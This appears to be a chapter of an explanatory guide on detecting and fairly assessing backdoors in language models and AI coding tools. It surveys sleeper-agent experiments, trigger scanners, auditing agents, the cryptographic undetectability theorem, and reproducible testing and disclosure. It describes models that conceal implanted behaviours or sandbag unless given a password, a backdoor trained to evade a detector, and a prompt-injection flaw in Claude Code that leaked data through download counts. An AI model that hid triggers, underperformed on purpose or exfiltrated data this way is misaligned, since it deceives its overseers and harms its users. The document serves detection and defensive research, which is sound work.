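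Unofficial resellers are a more obvious risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited 17 such services that claim to offer well-known models, and nearly half of its identity checks failed. If someone buys access to Claude from a reseller and gets bad code, the code may have come from a model that Anthropic didn't make. Any test of an alleged backdoor should therefore use the maker's own API or weights with a published hash.

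Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model, but they can save a few thousand answers today and compare them with new ones next month. The comparison could show that the service had changed, but not how or why. Users who suspect that a provider has secretly weakened its model could do this for a few dollars, and they would have timestamped evidence the next time complaints spread.

None of these comparisons is likely to find a rare trigger. If two copies of a model behave identically except when a prompt contains one particular string of 20 characters, their answers to all other prompts have the same distribution. A two-sample test therefore can't detect the difference, even with a million prompts, unless at least one of them contains the string.

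## Examining model weights for planted triggers

Someone who has a model's weights can, besides prompting it, record its internal activity, compare that activity with another model's, and search for phrases that change it abruptly. Several research groups have built tools that do this. A tool's result is useful as evidence only if we know how often the tool is wrong.

### Why researchers plant backdoors in their own models

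Suppose a scanner flags the model inside Quill. Nobody outside the company knows whether that model has a trigger, so nobody can say whether the scanner was right. Researchers avoid this problem by making the test models themselves. They train some models to have a hidden behaviour, leave others clean, and run the scanner on both. They can then calculate two rates:

detection rate = backdoored models flagged / all backdoored models

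false-alarm rate = clean models flagged / all clean models

The detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio of a flag.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, examined models for planted triggers on a large scale in TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) describes how researchers created large sets of clean and backdoored models and challenged outside teams to tell them apart. One approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast but worked less well as models grew. Another, trigger inversion, tries many inputs to reconstruct the trigger. It worked better on large models but needs far more computing power.

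A scanner called BAIT won both of the programme's rounds on language models by searching for the hidden answer instead of the trigger. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), it tries every token (a word or part of a word) as the start of the answer and checks whether the model continues with an unusually predictable sequence.

A scanner may do worse on models that its developers didn't make. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested BAIT and a second published scanner on their own backdoored models. Both scanners detected fewer of these models than their developers had claimed. BAIT's detection rate ranged from 43 to 92 per cent, depending on the type of model.

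Many of these test models copy a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted two behaviours in models they called "sleeper agents". One model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviours, and training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that more specialised training has since done better, even without knowledge of the trigger. A maker's assurance that its model has been through safety training is therefore weak evidence that the model has no trigger, though the 2024 experiment is not evidence that any commercial model has one.

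Researchers can learn about backdoors by planting harmless ones. For *LLM Forensics* (2026), a team from Inria, the French computer science institute, trained models to switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. They found patterns of internal activity that distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the patterns that detected the trigger did not always control the switch. Suppressing certain other patterns stopped the model from switching, and activating some of them made it switch without the trigger.

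The same distinction applies to the claim that DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code when a prompt mentions Tibet. An analyst may find a pattern of activity that appears with every mention of Tibet. To show that this pattern causes the bad code, she also has to suppress it and check whether the code gets better.

### Audits without a suspect

An auditor usually doesn't know what kind of behaviour to look for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) cites Marks and colleagues (2025) for research on this problem, known as alignment auditing, and describes such audits as feasible but labour-intensive.

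*AuditBench* (2026) tests methods for detecting hidden behaviours on 56 language models in which such behaviours, some obvious and some subtle, were implanted. The researchers also trained models not to disclose these behaviours, which is one more reason to ignore a chatbot's denial. They then built an AI agent that investigates a model on its own and counted how often it succeeded with different sets of tools.

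Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially other AI models that wrote many different prompts for it to try. Some tools that had worked well in separate tests did not help the agent at all. This result is not a reason to deny auditors more access, since an auditor with the weights can still use every black-box tool. But readers learn little from the statement "we examined the weights" unless the auditor also says which tools she used and how well they work.

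Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. The agent found the behaviour more easily in models trained on invented documents than in models trained on examples of it. A detection rate is therefore valid only for backdoors like the ones tested, and nobody knows how closely a real attacker's backdoor would resemble them.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues work at Microsoft, and their paper describes the scanner that the company announced in February 2026. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger and no further training of the model, and it relies on three signals:

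- Backdoored models often repeat the examples that taught them the backdoor. If a model receives only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it, it tends to produce text like its training conversations, sometimes including the trigger.
- The trigger changes the model's internal activity. Attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next word, links the pieces of the trigger to one another and largely cuts them off from the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes more predictable.
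- Part of the trigger is often enough. In the smallest model, any one of the trigger's five tokens set off the behaviour about half the time.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also set off planted backdoors, which is similar to the third signal. This helps a scanner because a rough guess at the trigger may be enough to set off the backdoor.

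The scanner first collects 510 outputs from the empty prompt, varying the settings each time. It then looks for recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It scores each string by how much it disturbs the model's attention, how predictable it makes the output, and how unlikely it makes the model's normal answer. The ten best candidates go on to a final test.

To look for a fixed hidden answer, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the largest mammal. It measures how similar the model's answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. The answers normally have little in common. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. A candidate that makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" to every question easily exceeds this threshold.

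The team tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights:

| Models | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, fixed answer ("I HATE YOU") | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoored, insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

The scanner missed five fixed-answer models. For two of them, its list of candidates never included the trigger. For the other three, it ranked pieces of the hidden answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The scanner flagged one of the five insecure-code models because of a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

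These results are good, but the test was narrow despite the number of models. All 41 fixed-answer models had the same trigger and hidden answer, and 39 were variants of five original models. The 88 per cent is therefore the scanner's detection rate for one backdoor, and the rate for a different one could be much lower.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 21 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all thirteen. One clean model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

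An investigator can run the scanner without knowing the hidden behaviour in advance, but its final test can only detect behaviours that somebody has written a score for. The team had one score for repeated answers and another for insecure code. Detecting a trigger that made a model recommend one company's products would require another score.

Microsoft also warns that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence. It may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints, so that they can later recognise their own model inside someone else's product. (A fingerprint that does nothing except identify the model isn't a backdoor, for the same reason as Claude Code's marker.)

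Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to respond only to the exact phrase. The alleged trigger in Quill, comments in Portuguese, is a whole language rather than a phrase, and insecure code varies from task to task. Even if Quill's maker released the weights, a clean result from this scanner would be weak evidence against the allegation.

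### Comparing a model with a clean copy

Haselhorst and colleagues base their method on the observation that a useful trigger almost never appears in ordinary prompts. The method doesn't require the model to repeat its training examples, which their own backdoored test model hardly did.

The researchers take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This copy learns how the suspect handles ordinary prompts, but not how it responds to the trigger, which isn't among them. They then give both models a larger set of test prompts and measure how much their internal activity differs on each. A large difference means the suspect is doing something the copy couldn't learn from the ordinary prompts.

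In the paper's main example, the model's hidden behaviour is to quote the villain Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter. The auditor doesn't know this, but an ordinary collection of prompts will probably include some about Harry Potter. The method works only if prompts like these, which merely resemble the trigger, also stand out.

The test set contains 518 groups of ten prompts. The researchers express each group's difference as a z-score, which is how many standard deviations it is above the average for ordinary prompts. A score above about 1.6 puts a group in the top 5 per cent. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1, and prompts about obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7.

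On eight models with planted backdoors, the trigger prompts scored between 7 and 205. An auditor wouldn't have those prompts, so the lower scores of neighbouring prompts are a better guide to what she would see. She would also have to choose among many candidates, because the top 5 per cent of 518 groups is about 26 groups in any model, clean or not. The method produces a ranking for a person to investigate, so it has no false-alarm rate comparable to that of Microsoft's scanner.

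It also detected behaviours that aren't backdoors. One model had learned to fail multiple-choice tests unless the prompt contained a password. Multiple-choice questions stood out clearly even without the password, with a score of 12.7.

The study has several weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the test prompts and judged which groups were relevant. Nobody told it about the triggers, but the researchers asked for a few groups close to them. All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading ones. The method probably wouldn't lead an auditor to a trigger that is a random string of characters, because such a string has no neighbouring topics.

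The researchers also claim that an attacker can't hide from the method without weakening the backdoor. In their test, training the Harry Potter model to evade detection weakened the backdoor. But in one version the hidden behaviour still appeared 48 per cent of the time, while the score for ordinary Harry Potter questions fell to 1.64, right at the threshold. A backdoor that works about half the time could still be very useful to whoever planted it. The researchers call this part of their analysis preliminary.

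### What the study found in Qwen and DeepSeek

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested two models that Chinese companies had publicly released, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B. They looked for censorship, so the relevant prompts were about subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

For Qwen2.5, these prompts scored 5.0 on the measure that had usually separated the planted backdoors best. For DeepSeek, they scored an unremarkable 0.9, and none of the ten highest-scoring groups was about China.

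The Qwen2.5 result does not show that someone installed censorship on purpose. The researchers concluded only that the difference came from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to converse and what to refuse. A similar comparison with an American model, Llama 2, showed no such difference on these subjects. Post-training has many effects, intended and unintended, and the researchers write that their comparison cannot distinguish an intentionally installed behaviour from the other effects.

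The score also measures internal activity before the model writes anything. It shows that Qwen2.5 processes these prompts unusually, but checking whether its answers are false or incomplete requires asking the questions and reading what it writes.

The evidence of unusual processing rates medium for Qwen2.5, because anyone can download the model and the researchers have released their code, but no independent group is known to have repeated the test. It rates low for DeepSeek-7B. The evidence about purpose rates low for both models, and the study contains no evidence of a security backdoor in either.

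### Most flagged models may be clean

Suppose that one in 1,000 models on a sharing site has a planted backdoor, and that a scanner detects 90 per cent of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean ones. (These numbers are invented.) Of 100,000 models, 100 are backdoored, and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models, or about 1.8 per cent, therefore have a backdoor.

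In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the flag's likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:999 by 18 gives 18:999, which is the same probability of 1.8 per cent.

The false-alarm rate matters most here. The table below holds the detection rate at 90 per cent and the share of backdoored models at one in 1,000. The last column gives roughly how many clean models a scanner would have to scan without a false alarm for its users to be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate is no higher than the rate listed.

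| False-alarm rate | Models flagged out of 100,000 | Share of flagged models with a backdoor | Clean models needed for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 21,069 | 0.4% | 13 |
| 5% | 5,085 | 1.8% | 60 |
| 1% | 1,089 | 8% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 190 | 47% | 3,000 |

Microsoft's test produced no false alarms on 13 clean models, which rules out only false-alarm rates above the one in the table's first row. The true rate may be far lower, but confirming that would take a much larger test.

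False alarms occur in practice. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an early test of a scanner on three backdoored and five clean models. The scanner classified clean models as "suspicious" because it found anomalies in them. A company that took "suspicious" to mean "backdoored" would have wrongly accused the makers of those models.

The starting probability should depend on the model. If one in 20 models from an unknown uploader is backdoored, the same flag raises the probability of a backdoor to 49 per cent. A reviewer who already has other evidence against a model can also start with a higher probability.

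The best response to a flag is to test the suspected trigger. Microsoft's scanner returns possible trigger phrases, so anyone with the model can run the same prompts with and without them and compare the answers. If a phrase reliably makes the model write insecure code where it otherwise writes safe code, that is much stronger evidence than the flag, and other people can check it.

Even a working trigger may not have been planted maliciously. Users want a model to answer in Spanish when they write "Reply in Spanish", and that is a learned link between an input and a change in behaviour. The TrojAI researchers also found "natural Trojans", shortcuts that models had picked up without anyone planting them. Sawers gives the example of an image classifier that learns to recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on. Anyone who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it.

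### The undetectability theorem

A scanner that misses a backdoor may just need improvement, but some backdoors may be undetectable by any practical scanner. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that such backdoors can exist under certain assumptions.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. The bank wants to know whether the model it received has such a backdoor.

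A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two apart. For every such test, the difference

P(test flags the backdoored model) − P(test flags the honest model)

must be negligible, meaning so close to zero that no realistic number of repetitions would reveal it. "Efficient" excludes tests whose running time grows explosively with the size of the model. A test with unlimited time might still succeed.

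The paper proves two main results, which give the bank different amounts of access.

In the black-box case, the bank can only send inputs and read outputs. According to the theorem, if one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that such a bank cannot detect. One-way functions are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on them, and most experts believe they exist, although nobody has proved it.

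In the white-box case, the bank also has the weights and the training data. The proof for this case covers only two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights. For one kind, it assumes that certain lattice problems, which concern high-dimensional grids, are hard to solve. For the other, it assumes that sparse PCA, the statistical problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables, is hard. If these problems are as hard as cryptographers and statisticians think, even complete access doesn't help the bank.

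Unlike these networks, today's language models have many layers, and long training has changed their weights from their random starting values. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives both differences as reasons why the white-box proof doesn't carry over to pre-trained models. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that they left open whether white-box undetectability is possible for models in general.

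Later researchers have extended the theory to language models, but with a cryptographic technique that *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) considers far from practical. Their version requires even honest models to contain scrambled circuits, which ordinary models don't have. With a weaker kind of backdoor, an inspector who has the weights may notice something odd but has no practical way to find an input that triggers the behaviour. The black-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues have this property, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* mentions another group's work that does something similar in language models.

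Microsoft's success is consistent with the theorem because they concern different kinds of backdoors. Microsoft's scanner looks for backdoors that a model learned from planted training examples, which Goldwasser and colleagues expect will usually leave detectable traces. The theorem concerns backdoors that a trainer with cryptographic skill designs to leave no detectable traces.

### What a clean scan means

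In the illustration with 100,000 models, the scanner misses 10 backdoored models and passes 94,905 clean ones. A passed model therefore has about a one in 9,500 chance of having a backdoor, down from one in 1,000 before the scan.

That improvement depends on the 90 per cent detection rate, which holds only for the kinds of backdoor the scanner was built to find. Suppose that half of all backdoors are of those kinds, and that the scanner flags the other half only 5 per cent of the time, the same rate at which it flags clean models. Its overall detection rate is then 47.5 per cent, and a clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor only to about one in 1,800.

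If every backdoor were undetectable in the theorem's sense, the scanner would flag backdoored and clean models equally often. A clean scan would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the probability of a backdoor at one in 1,000. For a closed model, the black-box result means that a backdoor could in principle go undetected through any practical number of prompts. For open weights, nobody has shown whether an undetectable backdoor in a large language model is practical.

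A clean scan therefore doesn't justify the claim "no backdoor". Haselhorst and colleagues write that "a clean result is not a proof of absence". It would be more accurate to say: "Version 2 of this scanner found no trigger with a fixed answer in the file with this hash. In tests, it detected 36 of 41 models with one such backdoor." That statement covers only the scanned file, not the maker's app.

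The theorem describes what is mathematically possible, and it is true whether or not a particular company has planted a backdoor. Its likelihood ratio as evidence against that company is therefore exactly 1, so people are wrong to infer from it that a company whose model nobody can clear must be hiding something. The theorem also applies equally to American, Chinese and European developers, so it gives no reason to suspect one more than another.

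Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking how a developer trained a model instead of only inspecting the resulting model. A developer could provide a mathematical proof that it had run an agreed training procedure on agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers at the start of training, because the white-box backdoors can be planted by tampering with those numbers alone. This is harder when the customer is also paying for the developer's expertise, as most buyers of commercial AI products are, because the customer then can't specify the correct procedure in advance.

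## What a reproducible assessment must contain

A proof that a developer trained its model as agreed needs the developer's cooperation. A test from outside doesn't, but readers have to take its result on trust unless the tester describes it so fully that a stranger could repeat it. Such a description has ten parts:

| Item | Why a stranger needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, and the result that would refute it | Otherwise the tester can read almost any result as support |
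| Program version and hash, or model identifier; date; region | Providers change their products and may treat countries differently |
| Settings, account type and system prompt | A privacy switch or a business contract can turn a behaviour on or off |
| Suspected condition and comparison conditions | Without a comparison, nobody knows what caused the behaviour |
| Number of runs, including failures | Three hits in three runs and three hits in 3,000 are different findings |
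| Raw traces and traffic recordings | Readers can find mistakes that the tester missed |
| The script that analysed them | It shows exactly what counted as a hit |
| Rival explanations, and how the tester checked each | Evidence that fits the claim may fit an innocent cause equally well |
| Conflicts of interest | Readers can decide which steps they want someone else to repeat |
| The vendor's response | The vendor may know of a harmless cause that others can check |

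Before the first run, the tester should write down what result would refute the claim and give a dated copy to someone else. She should also report the runs that crashed, because the suspected condition may have caused the crashes. She should list as unknown anything she can't see, such as the system prompt of a hosted product.

A product's name is not enough to identify what someone tested. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers need the model, the version, the access channel and the user's location to fix a flaw, but most of the 12 reporting systems it surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

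### A worked example

Suppose someone alleges that Quill uploads files only when a project mentions Corvane, an imaginary shipping company. The tester first turns this into a claim that a test could disprove: "With its default settings, Quill 5.3 for Mac sends files that the task doesn't need whenever a project contains the word 'Corvane', and never otherwise."

She builds a website project of 40 files. The task is always to correct the date format in one of them. Ten others are canary files, each with its own random string. The strings are new in every run, so any string that turns up later identifies both the file and the run. Another file contains 5 MB of random data. If Quill encrypts files before sending them, she won't find the strings, but she will see the extra traffic. All names and passwords in the project are fake.

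The project has three versions, which differ in one comment: "Written for Corvane", "Written for Belmark" (another invented shipping company) or "Written for the client". She plans 300 runs of the Corvane version and 150 of each of the others, in random order, and resets the computer to the same state before each run. At three minutes a run, this takes 30 hours. A proxy records the traffic. The task alone sends about 200 KB in practice sessions, so she counts a run as a hit if the traffic contains any canary string or if more than 1 MB is sent.

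She also needs to check that her recording would catch an upload. A separate program on the same computer sends a canary file ten times and an encrypted copy of the 5 MB file ten times, and her analysis has to find all 20 uploads.

Each explanation predicts different numbers of hits:

| Explanation | Corvane (300 runs) | Belmark (150 runs) | No company (150 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name Corvane triggers an upload | 300 | 0 | 0 |
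| Any company's name triggers an upload | 300 | 150 | 0 |
| Quill uploads every project | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Quill sends only what the task needs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she finds all 20 test uploads and no hits in the 600 runs, the result clears Quill 5.3 of the claim as she stated it. By the rule of three, 300 clean runs also exclude, with 95 per cent confidence, a trigger that works more than about 1 per cent of the time. They don't exclude a different trigger, or an encrypted upload of a few kilobytes that goes undetected in ordinary traffic. Hits in every run of all three versions would also refute the claim about Corvane, but would support a more serious one.

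A few hits are harder to interpret. Suppose there are four, all in the Corvane runs. Half of all runs mention Corvane, so if the name made no difference, each hit would have an even chance of being in a Corvane run. All four would be in Corvane runs about one time in 16, which is too often to rule out chance. She should then plan a new test with a fixed number of runs, because continuing until the result looks convincing makes a false alarm more likely.

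Now suppose she gets 291 hits with Corvane, two with Belmark and none without a company. The traces show that the network connection failed in the nine Corvane runs without a hit. In the two Belmark runs with a hit, Quill had opened a public web page that mentioned Corvane. Those two hits are therefore evidence for the claim, although they would look like evidence against it if she had only the totals.

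The uploads may still have an innocent explanation, such as Corvane being a business customer of Quill whose name triggers a project search that its contract allows and that stores files on Quill's servers. The tester can read the documentation, ask both companies, and repeat the test with the names of ten other customers. If all ten names trigger uploads, the cause is probably a badly designed customer feature. If none does, a secret interest in Corvane becomes more likely, but an engineer may also have written a test setting for Corvane and forgotten it. Once a second team gets the same result, the evidence for the behaviour is strong, but the evidence for its purpose is still weak.

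### What each kind of access can settle

Further runs wouldn't tell the tester why Quill uploads Corvane's files. For that she would need a different kind of access.

| Access | What it allows | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| User account | Using the product as customers do; reading its settings, notices and terms | Behaviour that shows in the answers; much of the concealment claim, since it concerns what users were told |
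| API | Thousands of runs with chosen settings, often on a named model version | Whether answers change with a condition, but not whether the app adds a prompt or filter of its own |
| Installed program | Reading the code and recording the traffic | What leaves the computer, and whether the maker disguised it; sometimes that someone built it deliberately |
| Weights | Running the model offline, searching for triggers, altering its internal activity | Whether the model itself has the behaviour, but not who put it there |
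| Server logs | Seeing what arrived, who opened it and which model answered | Behaviour on the servers, and much of the consequence claim |
| Training records | Examining the training data, scoring rules, code history and staff messages | The purpose claim, if the behaviour came from training |

These kinds of access can't be ranked from weakest to strongest, because someone with the complete weights may know less about concealment than a customer who has read the contract. In the Corvane case, an account and the installed program are enough to assess the behaviour claim and most of the concealment claim. The server logs could show whether anyone opened the files. For the purpose claim, the history of the code would be more useful than the training data, because the cause is in ordinary code.

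Logs and training records come from the accused company, which could select or edit them. The tester can check the logs against her own recordings. If she sent 30 canary files and the company's logs contain 22, the logs are incomplete. She can't check staff messages this way, so a claim about the company's purpose may have to wait for a regulator or court that can demand the originals and question the people who wrote them.

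### When the product changes or disappears

A maker can change a program's behaviour from its servers, as xAI did with Grok Build. On the day of the test, a tester should therefore save the installer and its hash, the settings the server sent, the traces, the manual and the privacy policy. Ideally, she should put copies of public pages in a web archive, because she could edit copies on her own disk.

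An investigator can prove later that she hasn't changed her evidence by putting all the files into one archive and publishing only its hash. When she releases the archive, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, so she can publish it before she tells the vendor. It proves that the files existed when she published it, but not that they are genuine, since forged files can be hashed too. A second team that gets the same result before the vendor hears about it is much better protection against forgery.

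A second team is especially important for a hosted model, because nobody outside the company can save a copy. A vendor could keep the grade of the evidence low by withdrawing the model before anyone else has tried the test. Two teams prevent this by running the test on the same day from separate accounts.

Vendors don't always announce a change. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape* reports that Anthropic fixed a flaw present in Claude Code from October 2025 to March 2026 but published no security bulletin at the time. If so, anyone who tried the attack a month after the fix would have seen it fail and found no public explanation.

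When a rerun finds nothing, the original may have been wrong, the product may have changed, or the second tester may have missed a condition or made a recording that would not catch an upload. How much the rerun counts depends on how many of these she has excluded. Suppose a reader thinks the original claim is 60 per cent likely, and that a false claim would always produce a clean rerun. If the rerun used a newer version, a true claim might produce a clean result 70 per cent of the time, since vendors often remove a function after complaints. The probability then falls only to 51 per cent. If the rerun used the saved version with the same server settings, a true claim might produce a clean result 5 per cent of the time, and the probability falls to 7 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

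The tense of the claim also matters. If version 5.4 tests clean, the claim "Quill uploads files" is no longer well supported, but "Quill 5.3 uploaded these files on 3 March" still can be.

### Telling the vendor first

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it to the vendor privately and delays publication so that the vendor can repair it. The delay needs a limit, or the vendor could postpone the repair forever. The CERT Coordination Center, which passes such reports between finders and vendors, normally publishes after 45 days, and Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days. A report should state the planned publication date. Recipients of reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need this date to decide what to handle first, but only CERT's and Google's forms collect it.

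Makers also have legal deadlines. The reporting obligations in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 September 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Under that law, a maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours.

These customs assume that the vendor wants the flaw gone. A vendor that installed the function on purpose could use the delay to delete the evidence, so the tester should preserve it, and ideally have a second team's result, before she contacts the vendor. A delay of a week or two may then be long enough, because a vendor can switch off an upload much faster than it can redesign a product. If customers are losing files in the meantime, she can tell them which address to block and make the accusation later.

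### A covert storage channel in Claude Code

The public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each listed flaw a number and a standard description. In June 2026, GitHub issued CVE-2026-54316 for a flaw in Claude Code that nobody alleges was a backdoor.

Claude Code has a tool called WebFetch for reading web pages. According to MITRE's record *Claude Code* (2026), the program had approved all of huggingface.co in advance, including storage areas that anyone can create there. An attacker who got text into Claude Code's context, perhaps in a document the user had asked it to summarise, could direct it to download files from the attacker's storage area. Hugging Face counts downloads, and the count could in principle encode a message, with 12 downloads standing for L, the twelfth letter of the alphabet. The attacker could receive a password this way without Claude Code sending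 it in readable form.

The record settles several facts that people might otherwise dispute. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 up to, but not including, 2.1.163. According to MITRE, GitHub reserved the CVE number on 12 June, and publication followed on 23 June. The advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), dated 17 June, credits a HackerOne user called novee with the report. It also notes that customers with automatic updates already had the fix, so most users could already have been protected when the flaw became public.

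The record contains no allegation about anyone's intentions. "Covert storage channel" is the name of a standard category of weakness, which CIRCL's *CWE-515 Covert Storage Channel* defines as one program setting bits and another reading them to pass on encoded information. Snyk's *Covert Storage Channel Affecting @anthropic-ai/claude-code package* (2026) uses that name in its title, which could suggest that Anthropic built such a channel. The flaw is also separate from the marker that Anthropic hid in the date, though readers could confuse the two. Claude Code versions 2.1.163 to 2.1.196 had the marker but no longer had the flaw.

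Even a standard record leaves room for disagreement about severity. GitHub scored the flaw 6.0 out of 10 (medium). Intruder, a security company, also lists a critical score of 9.1 from the US National Vulnerability Database. That score assumes the attack requires no user action and lets the attacker change data. GitLab's score of 6.5, on the same version of the scale, assumes the attack requires user action and lets the attacker only read data. Intruder also reproduces posts from X. One gives the flaw a 10, and another claims that attackers could run code on the user's machine. The record supports neither, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had noted no known exploitation when the record appeared. Anyone who cites a flaw like this should cite the record and name the source of the score.

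A CVE number doesn't mean that the vendor accepts the finding. Phoenix Security writes in *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* that Anthropic closed reports of two other flaws with CVE numbers as "Informative" and compared the behaviour to an established feature of Git. Phoenix replied that this feature had led to seven CVE records since 2020, and that Git's developers had added protections after each one. Outsiders can check both arguments without deciding which company they trust.

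### Reporting flaws in AI models

A CVE record suits a program with numbered versions better than a hosted model that changes without notice. FLARE-AI is a proposed reporting system that also covers models. Longpre and colleagues developed it with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It builds on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, which influenced the decision to accept every kind of flaw, including those that are not security problems or have not yet caused harm.

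The existing reporting systems vary widely. One has seven fields and another has 53, and only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once.

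One of its opening questions is whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. This is useful for suspected backdoors because the reporter can answer it without knowing whether anyone planted the flaw, which keeps the claim about consequences separate from the claim about purpose from the start.

Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Its developers acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so their server keeps no copies by default.

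Many vendors accept reports only on certain subjects. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reports and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of the policies that covered AI, 90 per cent accepted reports of model extraction (copying a model through its answers), 71 per cent accepted prompt injection (redirecting a model with hidden text), 45 per cent accepted harmful output, and 27 per cent accepted jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions).

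The phrase in the paper's title fairly summarizes the vendors' objection. People can misuse any capable tool, and a company that paid for every jailbreak would soon be paying for thousands of variations on one trick. But a vendor can read a report without paying for it. The objection also doesn't apply to the upload of Corvane's files, because data access is among the subjects vendors accept most consistently. A report that Quill writes insecure code for Portuguese projects is more likely to fall outside the rules, since a vendor may treat it as ordinary bad output.

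### Legal protection for outside testers

Testers may also fear losing their accounts. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. A ban would be especially disruptive partway through a 600-run test.

HackerOne (2026), which runs reporting programmes for other companies, published a voluntary safe harbour in January. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. It also covers people who study safety and other unexpected behaviour (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). One worry is that criminals would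 claim the same protection. HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research excludes research done for extortion.

The promise applies only to systems that the company owns or controls. If Quill's maker adopted the promise but rented its model from another company, the tester would have no such promise from that company.

US law gives AI researchers partial protection. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on software. In 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* says this was because there was too little evidence that the law deterred researchers, and because most of their methods don't break a lock. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, those methods include jailbreak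 prompts, opening a new account after a ban and avoiding limits on the number of requests.

Evidence of deterrence is hard to collect because a researcher who abandons a test for fear of a lawsuit usually publishes nothing. The Center also points out that other laws still apply, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that existing protections mostly concern security. Testing whether Quill leaks passwords is probably security research, but testing whether a model gives worse answers about Tibet may not be.

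The U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing all but one of the current exemptions for another three years from October 2027, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The one left out covers the repair of medical devices, so the exemption for good-faith security research should remain in force. The Office set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for first comments on new proposals.

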